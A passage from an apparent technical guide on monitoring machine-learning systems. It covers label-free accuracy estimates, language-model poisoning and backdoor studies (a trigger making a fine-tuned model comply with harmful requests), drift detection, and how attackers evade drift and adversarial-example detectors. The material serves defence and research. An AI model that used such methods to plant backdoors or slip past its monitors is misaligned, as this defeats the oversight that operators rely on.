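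*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an independent test of CBPE, ATC and related methods on chest x-rays. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 0.7 points on familiar data and 5 points on x-rays from other sources. CBPE's estimates of precision were far worse. All the methods performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was. That could be a problem in security too, since an attack campaign can change the proportion of malicious traffic within hours.

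Flühmann and colleagues also trained a model on images in which white bars usually accompanied the disease. They then tested it on sets where the bars were increasingly misleading. The estimates fell along with the model's performance but remained too high, because the model was overconfident in its wrong answers.

### Confident wrong answers

An attacker can cause the same error deliberately. Suppose the model gives each of the 200 disguised flows a 0.01 probability of being malicious. CBPE adds only 2 expected misses to its total, although the model missed all 200. ATC counts all 200 as correct because the model is 0.99 confident that each is benign, which is above the threshold of 0.62. Both methods tend to estimate higher accuracy when an attack makes the model more confident in its wrong answers.

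Better calibration on past data would not solve this. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. For example, two days can have identical traffic features even though a certain pattern comes from a video-call service on one day and from malware that imitates the service perfectly on the other. The model makes the same predictions with the same confidence on both days, so any accuracy estimate based on them is also the same, although true accuracy differs. Kivimäki and colleagues consider this kind of shift, where the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed, typical of adversarial settings such as fraud detection.

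*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer method for estimating performance without labels when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. An evasion attack can violate that assumption.

Experiments show that a model's confidence becomes misleading under attack. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports attacks on a detector of AI-generated images that cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 82.0% and raised the share of fakes it accepted as real from 1.0% to 35.6%. The detector was systematically overconfident under attack, so averaging its confidence would have overstated its accuracy.

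Attackers can also target the confidence score. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports such an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacker did not know which answers were correct, so they lowered high confidence scores and raised low ones. Wrong answers then tended to score higher than right ones on both confidence measures tested this way.

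These experiments did not test ATC or CBPE directly, and the tests of CBPE by Kivimäki and Flühmann and their colleagues did not include an attacker. But *Aries* (2022), which presents another label-free estimator, acknowledges that a strong attack could invalidate its estimates and calls this a common concern for all such methods.

### Choosing which requests to label

The company can instead pay analysts to label some of its traffic. If they check 1,000 of the 1,000,000 flows at random, there is about an 18% chance that the sample contains any of the 200 successful attacks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 15,000 flows.

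Targeted sampling can do much better if the company knows roughly where to look. Suppose a threat report describes an unusual padding pattern, and 5,000 of the day's flows match it, including 100 of the successful attacks. A random sample of 1,000 matching flows should contain about 20 of those attacks. This result depends on the report being right, so it makes sense to keep checking some flows at random from all traffic. Analysts can't treat the error rate in the targeted sample as the error rate for all traffic.

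Software can also choose which inputs to label. The method in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) requests correct labels when its performance estimate becomes too uncertain, starting with the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty. This tracks gradual change efficiently, but it would probably miss a disguised flow that closely resembles known benign flows, because the method would calculate low uncertainty for its label.

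### Why a backdoored model keeps its clean accuracy

With a backdoor, even perfect labels for all current traffic may show nothing wrong. If *r* is the share of live inputs that contain the trigger, then:

live accuracy = (1 − *r*) × accuracy on inputs without the trigger + *r* × accuracy on inputs with it.

Until the attacker uses the trigger, *r* is zero and the second term disappears. The first term stays high because the model can fit the poisoned examples by learning a response to the trigger, without changing its answers to other inputs. The random label flips in the SPATIAL trials did lower accuracy on clean data, because no trigger marked the mislabeled examples.

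Researchers check how well a backdoor stays hidden by measuring clean accuracy, the attack success rate when the trigger is present, and the model's behaviour on text that only resembles the trigger. A backdoor that scores well on all three is very hard to find by accident.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Researchers had generally expressed the amount of training data an attacker needs to poison as a percentage, which implied that larger models, with their larger training sets, would be harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

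The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this had little effect on the attack.

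Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

The researchers tested only simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour may require more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

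### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it generate lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, generated without the German instruction for prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

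Longer training does not explain the result, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues varied the share of poisoned lists in a fixed total of 30,000, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and was zero with all of them poisoned.

They found something similar in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The patch worked on those digits with or without extra clean data. Without the extra data, the classifier mistook only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. On images without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3%.

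Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task and has little reason to connect it with the name. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. They express this in a simple regression model:

strength of the backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

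Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean ones are added. The formula also implies that unrelated clean data adds nothing to the strength. In the experiment, the model indeed produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

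This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. The results may differ because their fine-tuning data always included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, so the contrast was already there. Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned two small language models on poison they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. The effect also has limits, since adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again at very low proportions of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to produce the German backdoor.

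### What a "percentage poisoned" gauge would show

Some dashboards might display the estimated share of training data that is poisoned. SPATIAL's complexity metric for poisoning is such a share. In Souly and colleagues' study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack the largest model successfully. A gauge that turned red at 0.1% would stay green until there were about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length. If it showed two decimal places, it would read 0.00% during the successful attack. A count of suspected examples, grouped by source, would be more useful.

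Clarke and colleagues found that a lower percentage of poisoned data can mean a stronger backdoor. A team that finds a suspicious batch might train a model on that batch alone, see no harm and approve it. The team might also dilute the batch with clean data of the same kind, which could make the backdoor work. It would be safer to remove the batch, or at least to test a model trained on the full mixture.

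Any such metric also depends on recognising the poisoned data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes three attempts to detect an attack that leaves every training label correct. None was reliable, because the attack's traces fell within the normal range for clean data. One adjustment detected the attack but missed most attacks that used false labels, and it rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

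A good detection score may not lead to a safer model either. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studied audits of training labels that an attacker had altered to plant a backdoor. It found that choosing an audit by its detection scores can produce a worse model than retraining after each candidate audit and comparing the results.

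## Can drift detection tell an attack from ordinary change?

A drift panel compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually taken from the training data, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. It doesn't need correct labels, so it can respond within minutes, whereas the accuracy panel can't update until analysts supply them. But an alarm shows only that the traffic has changed, and most changes in a company's traffic have nothing to do with attackers.

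### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct label. The probability of the two occurring together is

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how common the input is and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the label given that input. Either factor can change, and so can *p*(*y*), the overall frequency of each class.

| What changes | Usual names | Example from the traffic classifier |
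|---|---|---|
| Inputs, *p*(*x*) | Data drift, covariate shift, virtual drift | Staff switch to a new video-call service. |
| Class frequencies, *p*(*y*) | Label drift, prior shift | A malware campaign raises the malicious share from 0.1% to 1%, but each malicious flow looks the same as before. |
| Relation between inputs and answers, *p*(*y* given *x*) | Concept drift, real drift | A packet pattern that only the backup software used to produce now also comes from malware. |

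These changes often occur together. During the malware campaign, for example, the inputs also change because malicious-looking flows become more common. An evasion attack usually changes both the inputs and the relation, because the disguised flows make a benign-looking pattern slightly more common and a less reliable sign of harmless traffic. The inputs change less when the disguise is better.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples in which either the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs found the input change after about 1,000 examples but missed every change in the relation. Detectors that track the model's errors raised alarms even when only the inputs had changed, and an operator could mistake such an alarm for a reason to retrain. Oda's own monitor measures the two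 changes separately and made no mistakes in 40 runs. But it needs correct labels to measure the relation, and when labels arrived 1,000 examples late, the alarm was delayed by the same amount.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificially inserted changes. The detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the features were abruptly shuffled, but its average rank was 13.1 when class labels were swapped. Most detectors also did worse when the change was gradual, and an attacker can often choose to make changes gradually.

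### How the usual measures work

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring. It divides the values of a feature into bins, then compares the share of the reference sample in each bin, *q*ⱼ, with the share of live inputs, *P*ⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*P*ⱼ ÷ *q*ⱼ).

No term in the PSI can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality metrics for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

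These thresholds are rules of thumb that don't vary with the number of inputs or bins. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the number of live inputs. That is about 0.18 for 50 inputs and 0.0009 for 10,000. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for PSI, which a team could use to test whether a reading is larger than chance would explain.

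The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bins. Let *F*(*z*) be the share of values at or below *z*. The test finds the largest gap between the reference and live versions of this function:

*D* = max over *z* of |*F*ref(*z*) − *F*live(*z*)|.

With *n* inputs in each window, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ *n*). At this level, about one comparison in 20 causes a false alarm when nothing has changed, so a team that tests many features needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction sets one by dividing the 5% by the number of features.

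The KS test examines one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features combine, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) note in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. For example, long connections with few packets might go from rare to common while the overall shares of long connections and of connections with few packets stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Then:

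MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the live sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples.

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To judge whether this could be chance, the software combines the two samples, splits the combined data at random many times, and recalculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

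All three measures can use either raw inputs or learned features, which are numbers a neural network computes from an input, such as class probabilities. Learned features leave out much of the detail irrelevant to the model's answers, which can make important changes easier to detect. But different inputs can produce the same learned features, so some changes don't show up in them.

### What a 1% attack does to the readings

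Suppose a feature of the traffic classifier has ten bins, each with 10% of the reference flows. Hostile flows then make up 1% of live traffic and all fall into one bin. That bin grows to 10.9% and the other nine shrink to 9.9% each, so

PSI = 0.009 × ln(1.09) + 9 × (−0.001) × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.0009.

This PSI is less than a hundredth of the 0.1 threshold and about what chance alone would produce with 10,000 flows. PSI would reach 0.1 only if hostile flows made up about 12.5% of traffic.

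The KS distance can't exceed 0.01 here, because 99% of the traffic has the same distribution as before. The critical value falls to 0.01 only when each window has about 37,000 flows. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 features, each window needs about 76,000. If the hostile values lie in the middle of the feature's normal range, the distance is only about 0.005, and each window needs four times as many flows.

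The effect of hostile flows on MMD² is proportional to the square of their share of the sample. If a sample made up entirely of hostile flows gives an MMD² of 0.2, a sample with 1% hostile flows gives 0.00002.

| Hostile share of traffic | PSI, ten equal bins | Largest possible KS distance | Flows per window before the 5% critical value falls that low | MMD² compared with wholly hostile traffic |
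|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.1 | 370 | 1/100 |
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 37,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.0000004 | 0.0002 | 92 million | 1/25,000,000 |

The last row matches the earlier example of 200 disguised flows among 1,000,000 a day. The KS test would need about three months of traffic in each window, and the attacker may well have finished by then.

The company has enough traffic to detect a 1% attack with the KS test on a suitable feature, but with that much data the test also flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% male to 50.5% male. With samples of 100,000, the KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, while PSI is only 0.0001.

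### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested these methods on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class, or created adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method. They varied the strength of many of these changes, applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They also compared raw pixels with several kinds of compressed or learned features.

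The KS test worked best on the class probabilities of an ordinary image classifier, and MMD worked best on features from an untrained neural network. The table shows the share of changes detected at the 5% level, averaged over all the kinds of change.

| Images in live sample | KS, raw pixels | KS, class probabilities | MMD, raw pixels | MMD, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 14% | 20% |
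| 100 | 36% | 47% | 28% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 55% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | not tested | not tested |

The KS test on class probabilities detected adversarial images 43% of the time with 100 images and 83% with 1,000. The best MMD setup reached only 40% with 1,000. Detection also depended heavily on how many images were altered. When only 10% were altered, the KS test detected 54% of all changes with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000.

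Rabanser and colleagues did not test any share below 10%, which is ten times the hostile share in the worked example. They also state that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks, because it is easy to construct changes that do not alter the learned features.

### Making MMD sensitive to adversarial examples

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that an MMD test usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure but blamed the way people had used the test. They argue that MMD can detect adversarial examples if it meets three conditions:

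- The kernel compares learned features from a late layer of a classifier. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels needs far more images to detect the difference.
- The software tunes the kernel on part of the data under test, so as to maximise the chance of detecting a difference.
- The calculation of the p-value allows for related examples. An attacker may make several adversarial images from one original, and the usual shuffling method assumes that every image is independent, so it can cause too many false alarms.

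Gao and colleagues tested six attacks, mostly with batches of 500 images, and their version had the highest detection rate for all of them. It also did better than the alternatives on batches that mixed adversarial and natural images.

They then tried adaptive attacks, which targeted both the test and the classifier. The test still detected the images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. This is encouraging, but the adaptive attacks targeted a simplified version of the test with fixed settings, because the full version retunes itself for every batch. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later found that attackers could make several kinds of test, including MMD, miss real differences between samples. They propose a defence that trains the kernel on such cases.

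Whether a drift test detects an attack also depends on how much of the batch is hostile. Adversarial images may make up most of a test batch, but hostile flows are usually rare in a company's traffic. The company could raise their share by testing each sender's flows separately. If a sender produces 500 flows and all are hostile, that batch is 100% hostile. An attacker could respond by spreading the flows over many senders.

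### Alarms for harmless change

Even obvious drift may do no damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four tabular datasets, including bank marketing and hospital readmissions, on which a model lost little or no accuracy when the data changed. All five ordinary shift detectors, including MMD, separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had assumed were interchangeable. The sixes were drawn at a slightly different angle, which was harmless.

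Ordinary routines can also trigger a detector. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by monitoring pressure. When they compared one day with the next, the detector reacted to weekends. When they used week-long windows, it mainly found the leak, because each window contained the same mix of working days and weekends. Office traffic probably has a similar weekly cycle, so the company could use week-long windows too.

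Some alarms occur when nothing has changed at all. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With the common PSI threshold of 0.2, the results depended heavily on batch size:

| Inputs per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
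| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for a batch of 50, so it is unsurprising that at least one feature crossed 0.2 every day. The KS test raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days per month on average, and it detected up to 90% of the drift days when Singh shifted people's ages. MMD with default settings also rarely raised false alarms, but it missed nearly all the real drift, so a lack of MMD alerts would have been almost no evidence that the data was stable. Singh says the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are the same with and without it.

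False-alarm rates are hard to compare across studies. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to match alarms to changes. If a detector raises five alarms after one change, some studies ignore the last four and others count them as false. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved challenges of monitoring.

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when it can no longer do so. A second monitor, which checks only the inputs, then helps show whether the cause was an extreme input change or a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method with a proof that it resists raising alarms for changes that don't reduce performance. Such methods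 could spare operators many pointless alarms, but they would not show whether a harmful change was deliberate.

### Attacks that cause no alarm

Drift detection can miss an attack because it is too rare to measure, as in the worked example, or because it closely resembles normal traffic. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) notes that KS tests on single features miss a change in the correct decision rule if the statistics of the inputs stay stable. They would therefore miss the malware described earlier that perfectly imitates a video-call service, even if it produced far more than 1% of the traffic.

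A slow attack can escape detection if a team keeps updating its reference sample. Suppose the team compares each day's traffic with the day before, and hostile traffic grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. The KS distance between consecutive days is then at most 0.001. With 1,000,000 flows a day, the critical value is about 0.002, so the attack on its own is unlikely to cause an alarm. After 100 days, a tenth of the traffic is hostile. A comparison with the original reference sample could reveal this with a few hundred flows, if the hostile values are unusual enough. Keeping a fixed reference sample as well as a recent one therefore makes sense, although the fixed one will cause more alarms as legitimate traffic changes.

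Detectors that track a model's errors have a similar problem when the model keeps learning. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a random forest that updates after every example. The model often adapted so quickly that its accuracy recovered before the detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Small updates within the existing trees absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors. Such fast adaptation is good for accuracy, but the operator may never learn that anything happened.

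### Attacks on the detectors

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) says that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier. It calls changes aimed at that classifier "adversarial drift". An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too.

Hinder and colleagues proved that some common ways of choosing the two windows leave certain changes undetectable, however good the measure used to compare the windows. They ran MMD on streams designed to exploit a particular choice of windows. The p-values were usually between 0.2 and 0.7, and all but one of the combinations they tested raised no alarm. Detectors with different windows often found the same changes with p-values near zero, so a company can reduce this weakness by running several detectors with different windows.

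In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier together with a drift detector. The detector scored each file, and analysts inspected the 500 most unusual ones. An attack succeeded only if the classifier judged a malicious file benign and the detector did not rank it among those 500.

Attacks on the malware classifier alone succeeded more often when they changed the files more. On one dataset, the success rate rose from about 78% to 100%. With a detector called CADE added, making already large changes even larger could reduce the rate at which attacks evaded both the classifier and the detector, because CADE recognised the heavily altered files as unfamiliar. CADE thus limited how much an attacker could usefully change, but a detector built on the classifier's own internal features was much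 easier to evade.

Analysts in this experiment could inspect a large share of the files. On the same dataset, 500 files were about 8% of the total. For the company, inspecting 8% would mean checking 80,000 flows a day, and a smaller inspection budget would make the attacker's task easier.

Yang and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack in which the defender retrained both models on the files the detector had marked as most unusual. This is a reasonable way to keep up with new malware, but it meant the detector selected poisoned files for the training set. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the two models together.

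### What a drift alarm justifies

Suppose that in one year harmless changes set off the company's drift panel 20 times. The company also suffers two attacks, only one of which is large enough to set off the panel. One alarm in 21 comes from an attack, and half the attacks cause no alarm. These numbers are invented, but any company with frequent traffic changes and rare attacks will have a similar problem. A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety.

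Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that PSI can't distinguish a real change in the population from a change in how it is measured, so an investigation can start by checking the measurement. A software update that changes how packets are counted could turn the panel red even if the traffic hasn't changed. If the change is real, PSI's separate terms show which bins grew or shrank, and the logs show which senders were responsible.

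Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether drift is harmful using few labels. A second classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from reference inputs, and analysts label the ones it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the drift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample. For the company, that could mean labelling 1,000 to 10,000 flows from a day's traffic.

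A high error rate on those flows could still come from either a new legitimate service or a new kind of malware. To tell which, someone has to find out who sent the flows and what program produced them. Until then, the company should keep the new flows out of the training set because they could poison it.

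## How reliable are indicators that an attack is under way?

An attack indicator is meant to be more specific than a drift alarm because it responds to things that attackers do and ordinary users rarely do. Some indicators check individual inputs for signs of tampering. Others compare a request with earlier ones to catch an attacker trying small variations. Monitors for model extraction look at the pattern of queries from one user or across many accounts.

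Every such indicator misses some attacks and flags some harmless requests. Because attacks are usually rare, the false alarms can greatly outnumber the real alerts.

### When almost every alert is false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them hostile, and its detector flags 95% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones. The detector would produce 95 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of alerts would be real. An operator who opened alerts at random would read about 106, on average, for each real attack.

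Better detection barely helps. If the detector caught all 100 hostile requests, the real share would rise only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

A second check can remove many of the false alerts. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags. The first classifier can have a higher false-alarm rate because its alerts lead to another check instead of an immediate refusal. In the example, a second detector that had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently would keep about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. Real detectors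 would probably do worse, since a strange but harmless request may confuse both.

Grouping alerts by sender also helps. If one account sends all 100 hostile requests, it triggers about 95 alerts, while a typical harmless account with 100 requests triggers one. An attacker can evade both this grouping and drift tests on each sender's traffic by using many accounts.

### Detectors that judge a single input

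MagNet and Feature Squeezing are two well-known detectors for images. MagNet passes each image through a network that has learned to rebuild ordinary images, then measures how far the result is from the original. An ordinary image should come back almost unchanged. Feature Squeezing makes simplified copies of the image, for example with fewer colours, and compares the classifier's predictions:

score(*x*) = the largest distance between *F*(*x*) and *F*(*s*ⱼ(*x*)) over all the simplified copies *s*ⱼ(*x*),

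where *F* gives the probability of each class. Adversarial changes often depend on fine detail, so simplifying the image can change the prediction sharply. Both detectors flag an image when its score exceeds a threshold. For MagNet, the threshold comes from the false-alarm rate the team is willing to accept on ordinary images.

Early detectors of adversarial examples performed poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten, including the MMD test that Gao and colleagues later tried to repair, and defeated them all using attacks designed with knowledge of the detector.

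Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, helps explain why. Suppose a detector and a classifier work together reliably up to some distance ε. The detector passes unaltered inputs, and whenever an attacker alters an input by no more than ε, either the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn this pair into a classifier that withstands any change of up to ε/2 and never has to reject an input:

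1. Take an input that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2.
2. Search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector passes. There must be at least one, because the original is in that range.
3. Use the classifier's label for the input found. That input is at most ε from the original, so the label is correct.

In theory, a detector that reliably flags attacks can be turned into a robust classifier by searching the inputs near the one it is given, though the search would take far too long to run in practice. Tramèr used this result to check the published claims for 13 detectors and found that 11 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any researchers had built. A very high detection rate may therefore mean that the test attacks were weak.

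### Choosing attacks to test a detector

Researchers usually describe a test attack by its success rate and by how much it changes the input, which they measure with norms. If an attack changes one pixel value by 3 and another by 4, the L0 norm is 2 (the number of values changed), L1 is 7 (the total change), L2 is 5 (the straight-line distance) and L∞ is 4 (the largest single change).

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether these metrics indicate how easily a detector will catch an attack. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on a classifier of small photographs. From 100 images, they produced 18,062 adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, then tested the detectors MagNet and Feature Squeezing on all of them.

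Some pairs of images had nearly identical norms but opposite detection results. For example, an image from the DeepFool attack had an L2 norm of 10.717 and one from the BIM attack had 10.728, and their other norms were also close or equal. Both detectors caught the BIM image and missed the DeepFool one.

Puccetti and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict whether a detector would flag an image, using only measurements of how the attack had changed it. Besides the four norms, they tried eight measures of image quality, which engineers use to judge the damage from compression and other processing.

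| Measurements used | Accuracy in predicting MagNet | Accuracy in predicting Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| L∞ only | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| L2 only | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| L1 only | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Best single quality measure (PSNR-B) | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |

The quality measures predicted the detectors' responses with about 94% accuracy. A single norm did much worse, but all four norms together came within about three percentage points of that figure. Using several measurements seems to matter more than which kind they are.

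These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Each original photograph produced about 200 adversarial images, so very similar images could have been in both the training and test data. In a harder test, Puccetti and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and predicted the detectors' responses to it. The predictions were 100% accurate for BIM, but for the Carlini-Wagner attack they were only 40% accurate with MagNet and 32% with Feature Squeezing, both worse than a coin toss.

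A test can be narrow even if it includes many attacks. If a detector's response to BIM is predictable from its response to other attacks, a team learns little by adding BIM. Leaving out the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, could make the detector look much better or worse than it is. Puccetti and colleagues suggest grouping attacks by how they change the image and how detectors respond, then testing with at least one from each group.

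The study covers one classifier and two detectors, and its attacks targeted only the classifier. For network traffic, the image measures would have to be replaced, perhaps with changes in timing, packet counts and connection length. Operators also can't use the image measures to detect attacks live, because computing them requires the unaltered original, which operators don't have.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

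An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers has to search for an adversarial example, typically by sending many slightly different versions of one input to learn which changes affect the output. Each version may look harmless, but together they are suspicious. A stateful detector keeps a history of queries and flags a new one that is too similar to an earlier one.

Carlini and Wagner proposed this approach with Steven Chen in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), two years after their study of the ten detectors. They argued that keeping a history gives defenders a new advantage. Tramèr's argument does not cover such detectors because it concerns those that judge each input separately.

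*Blacklight* (2020) presents a fast version for images. It makes a fingerprint of each image in four steps:

1. Sort the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. Small changes usually leave a value in the same bin.
2. Slide a window along the binned values, taking 20 or 50 at a time depending on the image size.
3. Turn each window into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the contents are the same.
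4. Keep 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint.

By default, Blacklight rejects a query if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier query from any account. In the original tests, the attacks needed thousands of queries to succeed, and Blacklight often detected them after a handful.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and similar detectors against ordinary and adaptive versions of six attack methods, with 100 inputs for each. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six methods.

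| Data | Detector | Ordinary attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blacklight | 0% | 81–99% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | PIHA | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | Blacklight | 0% | 38–100% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | PIHA | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| Faces (CelebaHQ) | Blacklight | 0% | 73–100% |
| Faces (CelebaHQ) | PIHA | 0–39% | 70–100% |
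| Malware | IIoT-SDA | 0–91% | 30–100% |

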